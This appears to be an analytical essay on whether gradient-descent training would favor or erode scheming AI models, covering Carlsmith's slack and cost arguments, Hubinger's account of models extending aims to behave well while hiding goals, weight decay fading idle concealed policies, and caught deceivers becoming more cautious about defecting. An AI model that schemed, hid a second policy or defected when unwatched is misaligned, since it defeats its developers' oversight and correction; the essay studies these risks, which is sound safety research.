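Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for how far training lets a model fall short of the highest reward it could get. Even a small waste of computation makes training less likely to favor a schemer when there is little slack, but it may not matter when there is a lot. He thinks a difference of 0.1% in computation or 0.0001% in parameters could easily be outweighed by other influences, such as how much written reasoning developers allow or when they stop training. It is similarly uncertain whether the schemer's supposed advantage in storage matters.

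A small effect can still add up over a long training run. Suppose each step moves a weight by an average of μ in the direction that removes the policy, while the random choice of examples adds noise of typical size σ. If the noise is independent from step to step, after T steps

accumulated pull / accumulated noise = Tμ / (σ√T) = √T × μ/σ

If the pull is a thousandth of the noise in a single step, the accumulated pull equals the accumulated noise after a million steps. Using more examples in each step reduces the noise, so fewer steps are needed. Even a tiny cost can therefore matter if it exerts a steady pull.

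Gradient descent may not repurpose a concealed policy's weights for the main task, even if the main task might benefit. It follows the slope of the loss at the current weights and doesn't compare the current model with better ones elsewhere. Suppose a concealed policy can act only through certain ReLU neurons, and the weighted sum of each neuron's inputs is negative on every training example. Each of these neurons then outputs zero. Changing its incoming weights slightly leaves the output at zero, and its outgoing weights multiply that zero, so none of these weights affects the loss. Many language models use smoother nonlinearities, which let a little of the gradient through.

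The extra computation that scheming requires also doesn't easily produce a gradient against scheming. A network with a fixed number of layers takes the same time on an input whatever it computes, and Hubinger points out that speed in machine learning has usually been a hard limit of this kind. A schemer that stopped scheming would do better only if the network learned to use the freed neurons or steps for its task.

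According to the 2022 post, pressure for speed comes largely from developers' limited budgets. If a budget covers T passes through the network and each episode (one attempt at a task) takes k passes, developers can run T/k episodes. Allowing one more pass per episode reduces that number by T/(k(k + 1)). A million passes, for example, are enough for 100,000 episodes of ten passes but only about 90,900 of eleven. This gives developers a reason to keep k small, but it doesn't determine how gradient descent trains the model to use the passes that remain.

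Developers could deliberately add more pressure for speed, but Hubinger expects this to make models worse. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data did worst on new data, while larger ones did better. This is weak evidence about speed, because a smaller network has less storage as well as less computation. The cost argument also requires only some preference for faster models, not the fastest model possible. According to the 2022 post, a moderate preference would do little harm and would let developers train on more episodes.

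Developers of reasoning models can directly discourage extra reasoning by penalising its length. The 2025 post considers DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The author guesses that the extra reasoning needed for scheming would not have mattered in that model's training. If such a model started out with a short scheming passage at the beginning of its reasoning, the author estimates a 75% chance that the passage would survive a similar amount of training, even with a mild penalty on length. One reason is that the training method explores poorly. If nearly every attempt begins with the passage, there are few attempts without it to reward.

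The same author nevertheless lowered an earlier estimate of the probability of scheming in the first AI systems able to speed up safety research tenfold, from about 25% to 15%, for reasons mostly unrelated to the cost argument. The author argues that models learn largely benign habits of reasoning from human text, that the shared weights carry those habits into longer reasoning, and that current rewards don't push strongly towards scheming. The author also relies on the absence of scheming in current models' written reasoning. A commenter disputed this, citing a model that reasoned at great length about how to get its reward. The author replied that those examples came from prompts that pointed towards such behaviour, but agreed to limit the claim to regular training environments.

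### Room for a second policy doesn't make one likely

Packed models coexist because engineers trained them to coexist. The experiments show that suitable weights exist and that gradient descent can find them when the loss rewards performance on both tasks, but they don't show what happens when it rewards performance on only one.

Belrose and Pope describe an experiment that shows how large this gap can be. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a classifier for doing badly on held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50% and an ordinarily trained network scored 98.5%. Many of the bad networks had weights close to ones that ordinary training passed through, yet ordinary training did not lead to them.

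The comparison with scheming is imperfect. The bad networks fail on examples much like those they trained on, so any general rule that training finds will help on those examples too. A concealed policy can follow the general rule on all such examples and depart from it only in situations that training never includes. Still, the experiment shows that a bad solution can be close to the path of training without being a likely outcome.

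Belrose and Pope mainly criticise the counting argument, which infers that schemers are likely because so many different goals would lead a model to scheme. They point out that, by the same reasoning, we should expect networks to memorise their training data and fail on everything else. Carlsmith relies on a weaker version, in which the many possible routes to scheming are a reason not to dismiss it. He describes this as a move towards agnosticism. Belrose and Pope reject this weaker version too.

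Spare weights won't turn into a second policy by chance, so something in training has to build it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 1% of the weights could store about 140 million bits at 2 bits per weight. Many different settings of those bits would count as a second policy, but random values would almost never produce a competent one.

Hubinger proposes a way this could happen. Early in training, a model acquires rough aims that overlap with what its developers want. Once it understands the training process, gradient descent can improve its performance by correcting those aims or by extending them into the distant future. A model with long-term aims has a reason to do what training rewards, so it immediately uses everything it knows about what the developers want. Hubinger argues that extending the aims is more likely because it is the smaller change.

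The objection that training won't fill spare capacity without a reason has little force against this account, because here the loss rewards scheming for improving performance. But packing also adds little support to the account, since the schemer isn't a separate model occupying spare capacity. A different objection, from the 2025 post, is that current models know too little about how they will be graded, so gradient descent can teach the right habits more easily than it can teach a model to guess what earns reward.

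### One per cent of the weights, never used

Suppose two models have equal loss on their training task. In one, 1% of the weights hold a second policy that never acts in training. In the other, the corresponding weights hold nothing useful. Both models then continue training on the same task.

The two models have equal loss, so one form of the cost argument does not apply to them. Carlsmith distinguishes the argument that extra reasoning lowers a model's reward from the argument that gradient descent favors simple or fast models even when they earn the same reward. Only the second kind of pressure could favor one of these models over the other at the start.

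Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is a preference of that sort. At each step it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, a weight with no gradient from the task halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to 5% of its original value in 100,000. By then, a signal that passes through two such weights is down to 0.25% of its original strength. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, which slows the decay. Hubinger allows for this effect when he argues that a schemer's aims stop changing once they no longer affect its performance, "except for regularization updates", meaning changes due to penalties such as weight decay.

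A policy fades at the same rate whatever share of the weights it takes up, whether 1% or 0.001%, so fitting in few weights doesn't protect it.

Forgetting could remove the idle policy even without weight decay. The main policy keeps learning, which changes the features the idle policy uses, and nothing adjusts the idle policy to match. Networks forget old skills this way even when they have the capacity to keep them, so training may remove a second policy regardless of its cost.

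The policy would last longer if it shared most of its weights with the main policy, because training on the main task would maintain the shared weights. It would still need some weights of its own, at least for the switch, and these would decay. It might also survive if training ended before they decayed too far.

If a scheming policy occasionally acted by mistake, gradient descent would have something to correct, but the correction might not remove the policy. Hubinger expects retraining a model caught deceiving its developers would mostly make it more cautious about when to defect, because that is a smaller change than replacing its aims.

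A schemer of the kind Hubinger describes avoids the decay altogether, because its hidden aim is the reason for its good behaviour. The aim affects the output on ordinary inputs, so training maintains the reasoning that connects the two. But the schemer has to do that reasoning on every input. An idle policy avoids most of this computation, but nothing in training maintains the policy. Carlsmith suggests that even an active aim might not last. A model could store the conclusion that it should do well in training, and gradient descent might then strengthen that conclusion and remove the aim that led to it.

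In experiments on simpler agents, goals learned early in training could persist and influence the goals learned later. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the agents in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. This is evidence against assuming that further training erases whatever came before. The results apply more to an aim that still affects behaviour than to a policy that never acts, because a goal that influences later learning is still active.
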